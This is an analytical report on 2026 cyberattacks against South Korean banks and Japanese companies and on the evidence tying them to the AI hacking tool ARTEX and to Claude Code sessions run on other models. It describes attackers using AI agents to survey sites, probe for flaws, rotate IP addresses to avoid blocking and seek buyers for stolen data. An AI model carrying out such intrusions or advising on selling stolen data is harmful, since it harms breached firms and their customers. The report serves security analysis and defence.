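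The details of the intrusions come from Oasis Security, a South Korean firm that examined files from an attack server overseas. It described two break-ins at large religious organisations without naming them. In one, the attackers installed a web shell, a program for controlling a server remotely, and Oasis recovered more than 47 gigabytes of data, including payroll records and internal messages. In the other, they used previously leaked passwords and flaws in internal applications to reach records on about 89,000 church members.

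News reports often mentioned the attacks on the churches and the banks together, and they were similar in some ways. Oasis found signs that the attackers had used AI to analyse vulnerabilities, move through internal networks and extract data. The intrusions probably took place in August, when ARTEX was already available.

Oasis's findings, as Antoniuk reports them, do not connect the churches to the banks. August is also weeks before CrowdStrike's dates for the bank campaign. The only technical link Oasis reported was that the attackers had reused infrastructure from an earlier breach of a Christian content platform in the United States. This suggests that whoever attacked the churches may have been interested in religious organisations, though Oasis could not establish a motive.

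## What the attacker's servers revealed in the Korean case

The evidence about the banks is better than that about the churches, because CrowdStrike recovered the attacker's exchanges with AI tools. As of 6 October, the public evidence that the attackers had used ARTEX was thin. A server used in the attacks had a web page whose title contained a Chinese phrase associated with ARTEX. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, notes that neither Shinhan nor the financial authorities had confirmed the tool's use, and that the phrase did not point to any particular attacker. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October.

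### The open folders

CrowdStrike examined two servers, and the attacker probably targeted the Korean firms from the one that ran ARTEX, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). A text file in that server's open folder gave Claude Code instructions in Chinese on how a language model should carry out a penetration test.

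CrowdStrike took the second server, in Hong Kong, to be the attacker's main base. Coker lists what its open folders held:

- **Claude Code session histories:** records of the user's exchanges with the program.
- **Claude memory files:** notes that carry information from one session to the next.
- **ARTEX configuration files:** the settings for the attacker's copy of the tool.

The session histories matter most, because they contain the user's own words. The targets in these records overlapped with the institutions the press had already named. Because of this overlap, BleepingComputer linked the servers to the breaches with high confidence. CrowdStrike was less confident about who the attacker was.

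Another apparent match is weaker. CrowdStrike described two compromised systems, a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for staff at another, which fit what Shinhan and KB Kookmin had disclosed. But Coker writes that the attacker "reportedly" breached them, so CrowdStrike may have taken the descriptions from the Korean press. If it did, their agreement with the banks' disclosures is not independent evidence.

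The records do not prove that ARTEX carried out every stage of every intrusion, as the Russian outlet SecurityLab pointed out in *Нейросети научились взламывать банки?* ("Have neural networks learned to hack banks?", 2026). A person set the goals, worked with Claude Code and managed the servers. No one had confirmed that all the reported bank attacks came from the two servers, either. "The Korean attacker" therefore means whoever ran those servers, and other people may have been behind some of the breaches.

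Carelessness is a much simpler explanation for the exposed files than forgery, although someone could have planted them to mislead investigators. Other attackers have made the same mistake. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an open folder, found in June, that held victims' source code, attack scripts and logs of the operation. According to Bot Mutiny, the server from which VAPOR PANDA controlled ARTEX also exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts from time to time. A forger would have had to invent long working sessions that matched real intrusions, and then rely on somebody finding them.

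However, the attacker in the Korean case may not be typical of the people who use ARTEX. If investigators learn most from attackers who leave folders open, the best-documented attackers will tend to be careless.

### DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Claude Code

The attacker ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and also used two other models in Claude Code sessions, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Grok 4.6 from the American company xAI. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that passes its customers' requests on to a model. If so, DeepSeek would have seen the reseller's account and could not easily have told which customer was attacking banks.

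A Claude Code session can run on Grok because the user can change which model the program contacts. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. It sends the user's request to a language model, receives an instruction in return (open this file, run that command), carries it out and sends back the result. The model is normally one of Anthropic's Claude models, but the program reaches it through an internet address. The user can replace that address with one for another company's model, as long as the service there accepts requests in the same format. The program still saves Claude Code histories when this happens, even though no Claude model has taken part.

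The attackers in the June case combined the two in a similar way. The security company Deepwatch describes a "split-model" arrangement in which DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the actions. By that description, DeepSeek is the only model, and Claude Code is the program that acts on its decisions.

A mention of Claude Code in an account of an attack is therefore poor evidence that a Claude model did the hacking. The headline of Fischer (2026), *Hacker usa Claude para atacar bancos* ("Hacker uses Claude to attack banks"), goes further than the published findings. The attacker broke in mainly with ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek, and some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM and Grok. BleepingComputer's report does not identify the model behind the other sessions.

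A Claude model may still have been involved. The Reuters dispatch in Claims Journal lists Claude among the language models that the attacker used, and several accounts say the attacker asked "Claude" for help with selling data. But people use "Claude" for both the program and the model, so these reports don't establish whether the attacker used the model.

Anthropic could probably settle part of this question, because it can see the requests that reach its own models. It did not respond to Reuters, and BleepingComputer's report included no response from the company. Even a full statement might not cover everything, because Anthropic would not see requests from a session connected to Grok.

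If a Claude model helped to attack the banks or look for buyers, Anthropic has to explain why its safeguards failed. If GLM did, Zhipu AI has to explain that instead, and Anthropic could achieve little by closing the attacker's Claude account.

### The case for a Chinese speaker

CrowdStrike concluded that "the threat actor is likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated", and it named no group. It based this judgement on the use of a Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese-language prompts.

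"Moderate confidence" is weaker than it sounds, because CrowdStrike could use it for a claim that was only slightly more likely than not. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* ("CrowdStrike: known AI hacking is the tip of the iceberg, six agents tracked"), that analysts grade their confidence as low, moderate or high because numbers can confuse matters when a judgement combines many sources. When pressed for a percentage, he said that moderate means 50% or more.

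The prompts are the stronger of the two grounds, because someone working privately with an AI agent has little reason to write in a foreign language. The attacker might have copied the penetration-testing prompt on the first server from someone else, since testers can reuse standing instructions. A question typed in the middle of a session would be harder to explain that way. But even a fluent Chinese speaker need not be a Chinese citizen or live in China.

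The use of ARTEX is weaker evidence, since anyone could download it and other developers have made English and Korean versions. It is still some evidence, because a tool with a Chinese author probably attracts a disproportionate number of Chinese-speaking users. But it is not independent of the Chinese prompts, because someone who adopts a Chinese tool is also more likely to copy Chinese prompts written for it. The use of DeepSeek adds very little, given how many other attackers chose it.

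A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike named a China-linked group, VAPOR PANDA, so it was evidently willing to do so when it thought it had the evidence. Meyers said the firm was tracking at least six attackers who work through AI agents and whose languages include Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Spanish.

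Meyers gave that interview in Seoul, where he was meeting banks, technology companies and government agencies to strengthen CrowdStrike's position in Korea. Despite that commercial interest, the company was fairly restrained about attribution, even though it could have attracted more attention by claiming to know more.

### Motive without a plan

The evidence of the attacker's motive is in the Claude Code sessions rather than in the two grounds that CrowdStrike gave for its conclusion. Besides asking for help finding Telegram groups, the user asked where people usually sell data from Korean breaches. Meyers told 방 that the attacker ultimately seemed to want to make money from the banks' data, an assessment he also made with moderate confidence.

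BleepingComputer, however, reported that the records show no specific plan to make money from the data. That is compatible with a financial motive, since someone who steals customer data and has to ask an AI where such data is sold wants money but has not worked out how to get it.

A professional would more likely have found a buyer before stealing the data. An experienced trader in Korean data would already know where the buyers were, and a thief working for a client would not need to look for any. The questions are therefore evidence for a financial motive but against an established criminal business. This fits Meyers's view, as Moon reported it, that the attacker was relatively unskilled. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attacker may have made other arrangements in conversations that never reached these servers.

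It is also plausible that the user broke into systems partly to build a reputation or get a job. In another session, the user asked for a CV as a security researcher. According to 서 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서*, the CV was to present the results of the user's penetration tests. Security firms normally use "financially motivated" to mean crime for profit, so the term would not usually cover hacking to get a paid job.

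서 also reports that the Telegram account name the user gave for the CV appeared in a session spent looking for vulnerabilities in a Telegram marketplace for NFTs (tradable digital collectibles), and in traces of an attack on a Chinese payment platform. Both targets handle money, which favours CrowdStrike's reading. The attack on a Chinese company is also slight evidence that the attacker was not working for the Chinese state.

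Money is the most likely motive, and moderate confidence in that seems about right. The evidence for an organised operation with buyers waiting is much weaker. The user's questions show an interest in selling the data, but not that anyone bought it.

### The CV

CrowdStrike based its description of the unconfirmed suspect on the CV request, in which the user gave contact details, an age of 26, and a university and home in Guangdong. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's.

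There are decent reasons to take the CV seriously. Job applicants usually give employers real contact details, and the user presumably did not expect a security firm to read the exchange with the AI tool. The recurring account name also suggests that one person ran several of the sessions.

But the user had earlier given a date of birth in 2007, which would make them 18 or 19 in October 2026, not 26. At least one of the two is false, or they describe different people. A teenager might have added several years and a degree to look employable, in which case the contact details could still be genuine. The user might also have been writing the CV for a friend, or building a false identity from a real person's details, in which case tracing those details would lead to another victim.

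Stanciuc notes that Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and that the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. His answer is hardly evidence either way, because he would say that whether or not he was involved.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the details in the CV belong to the attacker, and a 70% chance that they are accurate if they do. Each claim is more likely than not, but the chance that the CV correctly describes the attacker is only 42%. The CV alone would therefore not justify calling the attacker "likely" a 26-year-old from Guangdong.

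Much of the news coverage lost this distinction:

| Account | Description of the attacker |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's conclusion, 7 October | "likely a Chinese speaker" |
| The Korea Times, headline, 8 October | "Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked" to the attacks |
| Coker, headline, 8 October | "Chinese Hacker" |
| 서, headline, 8 October | The "culprit", presumed to be a 26-year-old living in China |
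| Reuters, early version, 8 October | "may be a 26-year-old" based in Guangdong |
| Reuters, later version, 9 October | "likely a China-based 26-year-old" |

AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) carries the early Reuters wording, and Claims Journal carries the later wording. Meyers briefed reporters between the two versions, so the change from "may be" to "likely" might reflect something he said. But both versions quote the same conclusion from CrowdStrike's report, in which "likely" applies to the attacker's language and motive. In the later version, "likely" also applies to the attacker's age and country.

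The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Coker's text accurately reports CrowdStrike's judgement about a Chinese speaker, and 서 states that the available information is not enough to identify the attacker. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that investigators had more or less identified the attacker. As of 8 October, nobody had publicly named or charged a suspect, and the South Korean authorities had not identified one.

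CrowdStrike could have reported that the CV existed without printing the contact details. Publishing them might help other investigators connect this attacker to further cases, but CrowdStrike could have given them to the police privately. If the details belong to a bystander, the report has publicly linked him to bank robbery by printing his phone number.

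## The wave of breaches in Japan

By early October 2026 companies in Japan had reported more than 600 cyber incidents, already more than in the whole of 2025. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) gave this figure without naming its source. The most likely source is TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro, because a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times a week earlier had used TrendAI's data to make the same comparison with 2025. TrendAI counted 86 incidents in September, about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July, which implies about 73 in August and 63 in July. If the earlier months were close to July's level, the nine-month total would be about 600.

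### Who counted what

Nobody has published an agreed count of the breaches. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, gives the Commission's preliminary figures. *月間サイバー攻撃レポート 2026年11月（2026年10月の状況）* (2026), a monthly report from the Japanese security company ISR, covers the attacks reported in the media. The market research firm MM Research Institute counts leaked records instead, and the news agency Jiji Press published the firm's totals in *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026).

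| Who counted | What counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Cybersecurity incidents | 86 in September | About 73 in August |
| Personal Information Protection Commission | Reports of unauthorised access to personal data | 830 from 1 to 16 October | 303 in the whole of September |
| ISR | Attacks reported in the media | 114 in October | An average of 30 a month from April to September |
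| MM Research Institute | Leaked records | 460 million in October and November | About 206 million from January to September |

The Commission's count is the best guide to how many organisations were affected, because it does not depend on press interest. The Commission received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, against 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Reports arrived about five times as fast in early October as in September. Most of the 830 October cases were too small to make national news, and 588 of them affected fewer than 100,000 people each. But the count has a large gap, because it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

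The figure of 260 million people in that headline is about twice Japan's population because it counts a person again for each breach that affected them, so it can't show what share of the population was affected. MM Research's figure of 666 million for January to November, 13.4 times the total for all of 2025, has a similar problem. Jiji's English text calls these "cases", but they must be records, since the same article mentions a breach at one company, Arara, that exposed 81 million email addresses.

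Surveys avoid some of these difficulties by asking companies directly. AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit a third of Japan firms or their service providers* (2026) reports a Reuters survey in which a third of firms said that attacks had hit their own systems or an outside provider's during the year. However, that third may include firms that had nothing stolen.

All the counts rose sharply, so the rise is probably real. Its exact timing is less certain because of delays in announcing breaches. For example, ISR's October cases include a manufacturer that suffered a ransomware attack in August and published its final findings in mid-October.

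### Data theft from individual companies

The largest thefts that Sim and Teo list at individual companies were from consumer businesses. The software company SOURCENEXT had 22.51 million customer records compromised, the travel booking site Skyticket 14.64 million, Burger King 11.18 million, the grilled-meat chain Yakiniku King 10.78 million and the karaoke operator Big Echo 8.72 million. Together these come to about 68 million records, or about a quarter of the Commission's total of 260 million if that total includes all five companies.

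Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described the attackers' usual method in a paper of 26 October, which ScanNetSecurity summarised in *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026), or "Similar cyberattacks may continue". The attackers first survey a company's public websites and apps exhaustively. When they find a way in, they break into the web server, search the databases connected to it and steal data, mainly personal information, in a fairly short time.

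An intruder who controls a customer-facing website can often reach the records behind it without breaking into the internal network, as with the Korean banks' support systems. TECH+'s *Webシェル設置からの情報流出に注意喚起* (2026) reports that Trend Micro also warned in October of a rise in attacks that start from public servers, including those in which the intruder installs a web shell.

The National Cybersecurity Office noted that attackers had moved beyond their usual targets, online shops. A restaurant chain may spend much less on security than an online retailer, but it can still hold millions of customer records that thieves could sell.

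On 28 October, Sony Life Insurance, the discount retailer Don Quijote, the games publisher Bandai Namco Entertainment, and Kyushu University and its hospital also said that intruders might have obtained personal data. Two days later, Ryohin Keikaku (which runs the Muji shops), the restaurant operator Matsuya Foods and the airline All Nippon Airways made similar announcements. Some of these possible leaks may prove smaller than feared, or may not have happened.

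No public evidence specifically links the thefts at SOURCENEXT, Skyticket, Burger King, Yakiniku King or Big Echo to AI or ARTEX. The same is true of the companies that came forward on 28 and 30 October.

### Supplier breaches

Many of the companies that announced leaks in October had lost data held outside their own systems. ISR counted 31 cases that began at a cloud service, a contractor or another company in the same group, compared with three in the previous six months.

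The breach at Scala Communications, which provides IT services to other companies, was typical. It exposed about 220,000 records belonging to customers of Daiwa Securities and 100,000 belonging to customers of Citizen Watch. A security test of Daiwa's own network would not have found the weakness, and Daiwa's customers had probably never heard of Scala.

The breach at Arara, which sends emails for other companies, was much larger. An email address is less useful to a criminal than a bank customer's income, but a list showing which companies someone deals with makes it easier to write a convincing fake message.

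The breach of Arcadia, which runs emergency alert systems, affected the most organisations. There were nearly 800, including at least 111 municipalities that use the systems to warn residents of disasters. Losing access to these systems could do more harm than losing data. On 16 October, the internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told local governments to have more than one way of sending out disaster information.

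Supplier breaches also inflate the counts, so the 830 reports that the Commission received in early October may come from far fewer break-ins. As a rough check, removing the 31 supplier cases from ISR's October count lowers it from 114 to 83, still nearly three times the monthly average for April to September. Supplier breaches therefore explain about a third of the rise in ISR's figures.

That estimate may be too low. Transport and communications companies accounted for 46 of the October cases, as many as in the previous six months combined. ISR thought attackers had probably hit systems shared across the industry. Some of those companies may have announced a breach without saying, or knowing, that it began outside their own systems.

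An official at MM Research said that companies should audit their contractors' systems as well as their own, and that contractors should hold as little client data as possible. The second suggestion is probably more useful, because data that a contractor has already deleted can't leak. Audits are harder, since a client may have dozens of contractors, and a small client has little power to make a large contractor accept an inspection.

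No public evidence links the breaches at Scala, Arara or Arcadia to AI or to ARTEX. As of 9 October, the authorities were still investigating whether attackers had used AI in many of the recent cases. Reuters reported that day that Daiwa was among the companies affected.

### Ransomware

On 7 October, IDC Frontier, a SoftBank subsidiary that provides cloud computing and data centres, said a ransomware attack on its cloud system had disabled services for 495 companies and municipalities. Nissui, which distributes frozen food, had to halt shipments to 1,200 business partners. The websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters also went down.

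IDC Frontier's case was both a supplier breach and a ransomware attack. Scala's client Daiwa could keep trading after the leak, but in the IDC Frontier case Nissui could not ship food because another company had lost the use of its computers. Ransomware attacks can also expose data, and the manufacturer in ISR's report found that the attack on it had locked files on its servers and might have leaked information on 11,712 people.

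Ransomware was already a serious problem in Japan before the autumn. Police received 123 reports of it in the first half of 2026, the most in any half-year since they began counting in 2020, according to *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先* (春夏冬, 2026). About half of the intruders got in through VPN devices, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside, and about 60% of the victims were small or medium-sized businesses.

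ARTEX can't explain that record, because Autumn-27 did not publish the tool until July. Other AI tools could have contributed, but criminals were breaking in through neglected VPN devices before AI agents could do this. No public evidence ties the attack on IDC Frontier to AI or to ARTEX.

### How much of the wave involved AI

Most accounts of the Japanese breaches describe them as AI attacks. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) describes an intense wave of "AI-powered" attacks, and *Double Trouble* reports that AI tools are thought to be behind many of the breaches. The National Cybersecurity Office considered it highly likely that attackers were using AI to survey their targets and break in.

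Before anyone had reported finding ARTEX in Japan, experts from three security firms reached a similar view in a joint blog post for Macnica, a Japanese technology company. They called the situation abnormal and wrote that AI misuse had become harder to deny than to accept, as 井上 (2026) reported in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* on 8 October. At that stage, the argument rested largely on the pattern of the attacks. Many unrelated companies were suffering similar intrusions at once, as one would expect if attackers had automated the search for weak websites.

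A pattern like this is decent evidence about the wave as a whole but poor evidence about any one company. Even if AI agents carried out most of the October intrusions, someone using an ordinary scanner could have broken into Burger King. Conventional scanners can also survey thousands of websites, so the number of targets alone does not show that AI was involved. The logs and attack servers that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae and JPCERT/CC examined are better evidence.

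Those findings cover only part of the wave. The ARTEX server that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found had about 20 targets. Even if the attackers had breached them all, that would equal less than 3% of the reports the Commission received in the first 16 days of October. Other servers must have been involved, and they may not all have run ARTEX. TrendAI found an operation that linked 44 AI agents to automate everything from reconnaissance to data theft, according to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). The agents had tested at least 19 organisations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan.

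AI may also help to explain why attackers turned to Japan. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, told Reuters that AI had largely erased the language barriers that once hindered foreign hackers. This is plausible for attacks in which the intruder has to read or write Japanese, for example to understand an administrator's page or send staff a fake message. Language matters less for SQL injection, which works the same way in any language. Kim Seung-joo, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Sim and Teo that Japan and South Korea attract attackers because they are highly digitised and have many companies with money.

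### The breach at GMO Internet

Of the October breaches, the one at GMO Internet probably did the most damage to individual customers. GMO Internet announced it on 21 October, two days after GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a firm in the same group, reported finding ARTEX.

The attackers broke into Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, a service that rents Windows servers to foreign-exchange traders. These customers use programs such as MetaTrader 4 and 5, which can place trades automatically at any hour, so they need a computer that is always on. Many had stored their brokerage logins on the rented servers. According to *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* (Stan, 2026), the intruders installed malware on some of the servers and may have exposed those logins. The breach may have affected up to 26,739 servers.

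From 21 October, customers reported trades that they had not made, and several people told Japanese media that they had lost huge amounts of money. At the Korean banks, by contrast, the regulator knew of no individual customer who had lost money. The breach also affected companies that the attackers had not broken into. On 22 October, the broker OANDA Japan warned its customers that their MT4 and MT5 logins might be exposed, and it briefly held withdrawals while it checked their security.

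The attackers then demanded money, threatening to keep placing orders through accounts at more than 70 brokers in Japan and abroad, publish customer and company data, and launch a ransomware attack. The threat of further orders gave them more leverage than most data thieves have, because losses could grow every day until GMO and the brokers shut them out. GMO asked exchanges and brokers to block access from the service and end all active sessions.

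The company made the demand public on 24 October, when it also asked the government to act against the attackers' servers. It refused to pay, saying that payment would not guarantee that the attackers would delete the data or stop misusing it. Masatoshi Kumagai, the group's founder and chief executive, later revealed on his blog that the attackers had asked for $50 million, about 7.9 billion yen, according to News On Japan's *GMO Refuses to Pay $50 Million Cyberattack Ransom*. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA puts the ransom at $1 million, probably confusing it with the $1 million reward GMO offered for information about the attackers.

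On 27 October a website appeared with personal information that seemed to belong to a GMO customer. It was offline by about 4 a.m. the next day, after GMO worked with other companies on the problem, according to *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026). Visitors could have copied the data before then. GMO later acknowledged that the attackers had also deployed ransomware.

No public evidence ties the breach to AI or ARTEX, or shows that the attackers chose GMO because its sister company had exposed an attack server. Two days is a short time to plan and carry out such a large intrusion, and thousands of trading accounts would have been an attractive target anyway.

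### The warnings GMO did not act on

Kumagai held his first press conference about the breach on 2 November. He admitted that the service had security flaws and that the company had failed to act after experts told it about problems with its systems, according to *GMO Internet Chief Admits Security Flaws over Unauthorized Access* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, describes the warning as an internal one about a systemic weakness.

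InternetUA's *У Японії кібератаку на GMO пов’язали з хакерами КНДР* (2026), which summarises a report in The Japan Times, states that a GMO subsidiary had allegedly pointed out the vulnerability two years earlier. Kumagai admitted the warning and the failure to act, but the two-year figure does not appear in either dispatch from the press conference.

If the date is right, the breach supports the specialists who said that talk of AI was distracting companies from old weaknesses. GMO had two years to fix a known problem and could have done so without knowing anything about AI agents. The group also included people who test other companies' security for a living.

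GMO disclosed another failure around the same time. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found that, from November 2017 to September 2026, outsiders could have accessed data on nearly 2,500 companies and more than 45,000 people through GMO Trust Login, a service that manages logins for businesses. GMO discovered the problem in September and restricted access. The finding does not establish that anyone took the data.

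The breach does not discredit the ARTEX finding. A good security firm can belong to a group that neglects its advice, and its evidence about attacks on other companies should be judged on its merits. Its findings call for more caution when it investigates its own group, as it did with Trust Login, because they affect its parent's reputation and legal position.

### The suspected North Korean link

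GMO's own analysis suggested that a group linked to North Korea was probably responsible, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which cited people close to the matter. EconoTimes' *GMO Analysis Points to North Korea-Linked Group in October Attack* (2026) relays that report and describes a separate finding that someone visited the website where the attackers claimed responsibility from five IP addresses that a North Korea-linked group had used before.

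Five matching IP addresses are less likely to be a coincidence than one. But the addresses belonged to visitors to the website, who may not have attacked GMO. Security researchers, journalists and other criminals would also have had reasons to visit. Visits made before the site was publicly known would be much better evidence, since few people apart from its creators would have known where to find it. Attackers also share and rent servers, which weakens any link based on IP addresses.

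GMO also has an interest in who is blamed, because a company that ignored a warning looks less negligent if its attacker was a well-resourced, state-backed group. Kyodo's sources may still be right, but the link would be more convincing if police or an outside firm had confirmed it.

The demand for money does not make a North Korean group less likely, because blockchain firms had just blamed one for the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Harumichi Yuasa, a professor at Meiji University, had told Sim and Teo that there was no evidence of direct state involvement in the Japanese attacks, but he was speaking about the wider wave, several days before GMO announced its breach.

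As of 2 November, the government had declined to comment on the case, including on possible suspects. GMO's security unit had given the police what it called important information about the attackers, and the reward offer had drawn more than 400 submissions.

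## How the Japanese breaches were tied to ARTEX

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae and JPCERT/CC both found ARTEX on servers that they believed attackers were using, but neither named a Japanese company that attackers had breached with it. Between 7 October and 14 November, specialists based the case against ARTEX first on the pattern of the breaches, then on records of the attackers' traffic, and finally on evidence from the attackers' own machines.

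### The pattern of the breaches

The joint post *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (roughly, "On the run of data leaks from web systems", 2026) appeared on Macnica's blog on 7 October. 井上 attributes it to Yutaka Sejiyama of Macnica, Motohiko Sato of ITOCHU Cyber & Intelligence and Yosuke Hasegawa of Secure Sky Technology. Sejiyama had counted 265 leaks from Japanese organisations' web systems that became public between January 2024 and 6 October 2026, with 62 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 119 in 2026. Of the 2026 cases, 81 came after the end of June, so the rate rose from about six a month in the first half of the year to about 25 a month since July.

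Sejiyama counted a breach at a contractor as one case, however many clients announced it, so such breaches do not inflate his count. He also left out ransomware, phishing against hotel booking systems and logins with passwords stolen from other services. But he included only cases he thought resembled the current run of break-ins, and excluded those he attributed to other groups. His count is good evidence that something changed in the summer, but it can't show that the cases are related, because he chose them partly on that assumption.

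ARTEX is unlikely to have started the rise, though it may have sustained it. The rise began in July, the month Autumn-27 published ARTEX, but companies take so long to announce leaks that many of the July cases probably began before anyone could download the tool.

The authors relied on two features of the breaches, one of which was the odd variety of targets. Besides online shops, where attackers had usually sought credit card numbers, the victims now included a library catalogue, a seat-booking system for a sightseeing train, a university's seminar-house booking system and a refund service for show tickets. Some of the stolen data was hard to misuse on its own. In 11 of the 81 cases since July, it consisted only of details such as names and contact information. The authors inferred that attackers were trying any public website that held personal data and taking whatever they could get.

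The other feature was the method. The authors concluded that attackers were searching each site for any flaw they could use, including mistakes peculiar to that site. Attackers had mostly neglected these mistakes because, unlike flaws in shared software, they have to be found separately on each site. In the incidents that the authors had helped to investigate, attackers explored whole sites, used the pages and the interfaces for apps (APIs) in the normal way, and looked for places where they could extract information. Some took apart smartphone apps to find the keys that the apps use to identify themselves to an API, so that their own requests would look legitimate. Attackers also used weak passwords and known vulnerabilities.

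The search for site-specific mistakes points towards AI because conventional scanners can miss them. For example, a booking site might let anyone who changes a number in the web address see a stranger's reservation. A scanner may receive an ordinary page and find nothing wrong, but a language model can read the page and detect that it shows somebody else's name.

Outsiders can't easily check the finding that attackers were probing for site-specific mistakes, among other flaws, because companies had published so little about how they were breached. Of the 81 announcements since July, 65 did not explain the cause well enough to classify it. Of the other 16, nine described flaws in products or shared software, four involved passwords or other credentials, and only three involved mistakes specific to the site. The finding therefore depends mainly on the paper's own casework. It may well be right,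 since a company that doesn't explain a breach may still have suffered one caused by a site-specific mistake.

The authors had found no case in which attackers used AI to discover a previously unknown flaw in shared software, and no log or trace that proved AI was used at all. As 井上 summarized their argument, nobody could realistically search so many sites so thoroughly by hand. This argument makes manual searching unlikely, but it does less to rule out conventional scanners.

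Kazuhiro Nakanishi, who follows web security at the American company Akamai, reached a similar conclusion in ITmedia's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026). He said that outsiders could not tell whether AI was involved in a particular incident, but that it would be more unnatural to think it was not. He explained that human attackers have tended to try one serious vulnerability on many targets, while the recent attackers seemed to combine several minor weaknesses to get in, which AI does much better than people.

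Nakanishi drew this pattern partly from companies' public statements, so the gaps Macnica found in those statements also weaken his argument. He added that attackers with access to AI would almost certainly use it. That is sensible, but it applies equally to almost any attack in 2026, so it doesn't help distinguish one from another.

### What the logs added

The Macnica post listed IP addresses that companies should look for in their records. JPCERT/CC published its own guidance on 8 October, describing the attackers' methods and the traces they leave, according to INTERNET Watch's *JPCERT/CC、相次ぐ不正アクセス事案について攻撃手法や対策をまとめたページを公開* (2026). Other security firms could then search their own data for the same attackers.

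Cyber Security Cloud, a Japanese web security company, did so within a day. *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026), or "Recent break-ins in Japan may be attacks by AI agents", described what looked like a single attacker using 326 IP addresses to send more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes.

This works out to one request every two seconds, which is slow for an automated scanner, and fewer than four requests per address. Many websites block an address that sends too many requests, but so few would look like they came from an ordinary visitor. The attacker was evidently trying to avoid notice, which anyone who can rent enough addresses can do without AI.

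The sequence of the requests is better evidence. The attacker first tried to get past the login page with SQL injection, then logged in with their own account, and then looked for a way to steal other users' loyalty points. Cyber Security Cloud thought the attacker was judging each reply before deciding what to send next, and described this as "like an AI agent". The comparison is fair, but a patient person with a few scripts could have worked through the same stages, so it doesn't prove that an AI agent was involved.

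GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae published its first post on 14 October (the date in the post's web address) or 15 October (the date 梅林 gives). The firm had examined forensic logs, and Daiki Fukumori, the head of its cybercrime centre, also drew on research into distinguishing human attacks from AI attacks in such logs. According to 梅林, he considered it almost certain that the attackers had used AI. In its second post, the firm described the earlier conclusion slightly less strongly, as a high probability.

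梅林 describes two of the techniques in the first post. Attackers switched among hundreds of IP addresses to avoid being blocked, much as Cyber Security Cloud had observed. The two firms may have been watching the same people, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

The attackers' other technique was to use AI to look for flaws in software versions that public vulnerability notices did not list. These notices usually list the versions that a flaw affects, so a company whose version was not listed could still be vulnerable. The technique is between exploiting a known flaw and discovering a new one, and the work is tedious for a person. It is compatible with Macnica's finding that no unknown flaws were involved, provided that the attackers started from flaws that were already public.

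By mid-October, there was good evidence that AI agents had taken part in some of the attacks. It did not show that ARTEX was among them, since another agent could have produced much the same traffic.

### The server that ran ARTEX

Fukumori named ARTEX in a second post, on 19 October. While investigating the source of intrusions at Japanese companies, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had found that the attackers were using ARTEX. It then worked with outside organisations to study the server's targets. These included about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran sites in the same line of business. Almost none of the targets were outside Japan.

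This is much stronger evidence than the logs. The firm traced real intrusions back to a machine, so it had reason to think somebody was using the tool for crime. It must also have seen more than the login page of an ARTEX installation, because it could list the targets. But the text of the post does not explain how the firm obtained this information or how it recognised the tool. CrowdStrike's conclusions in the Korean case are easier for other researchers to assess because it described the files it had found.

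The firm compared its findings with CrowdStrike's and concluded that the attackers ran separate campaigns, each targeting one industry in one country from its own server. It then searched for other servers that fit this pattern and found six that also used AI and focused on Japanese companies.

| Server | Main targets | What the firm reported about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The original server | About 20 Japanese companies, nine in one unnamed line of business | ARTEX |
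| Server 1 | Digital gifts, retail distribution | AI, with no tool named |
| Server 2 | Education, gifts, printing | AI, with no tool named |
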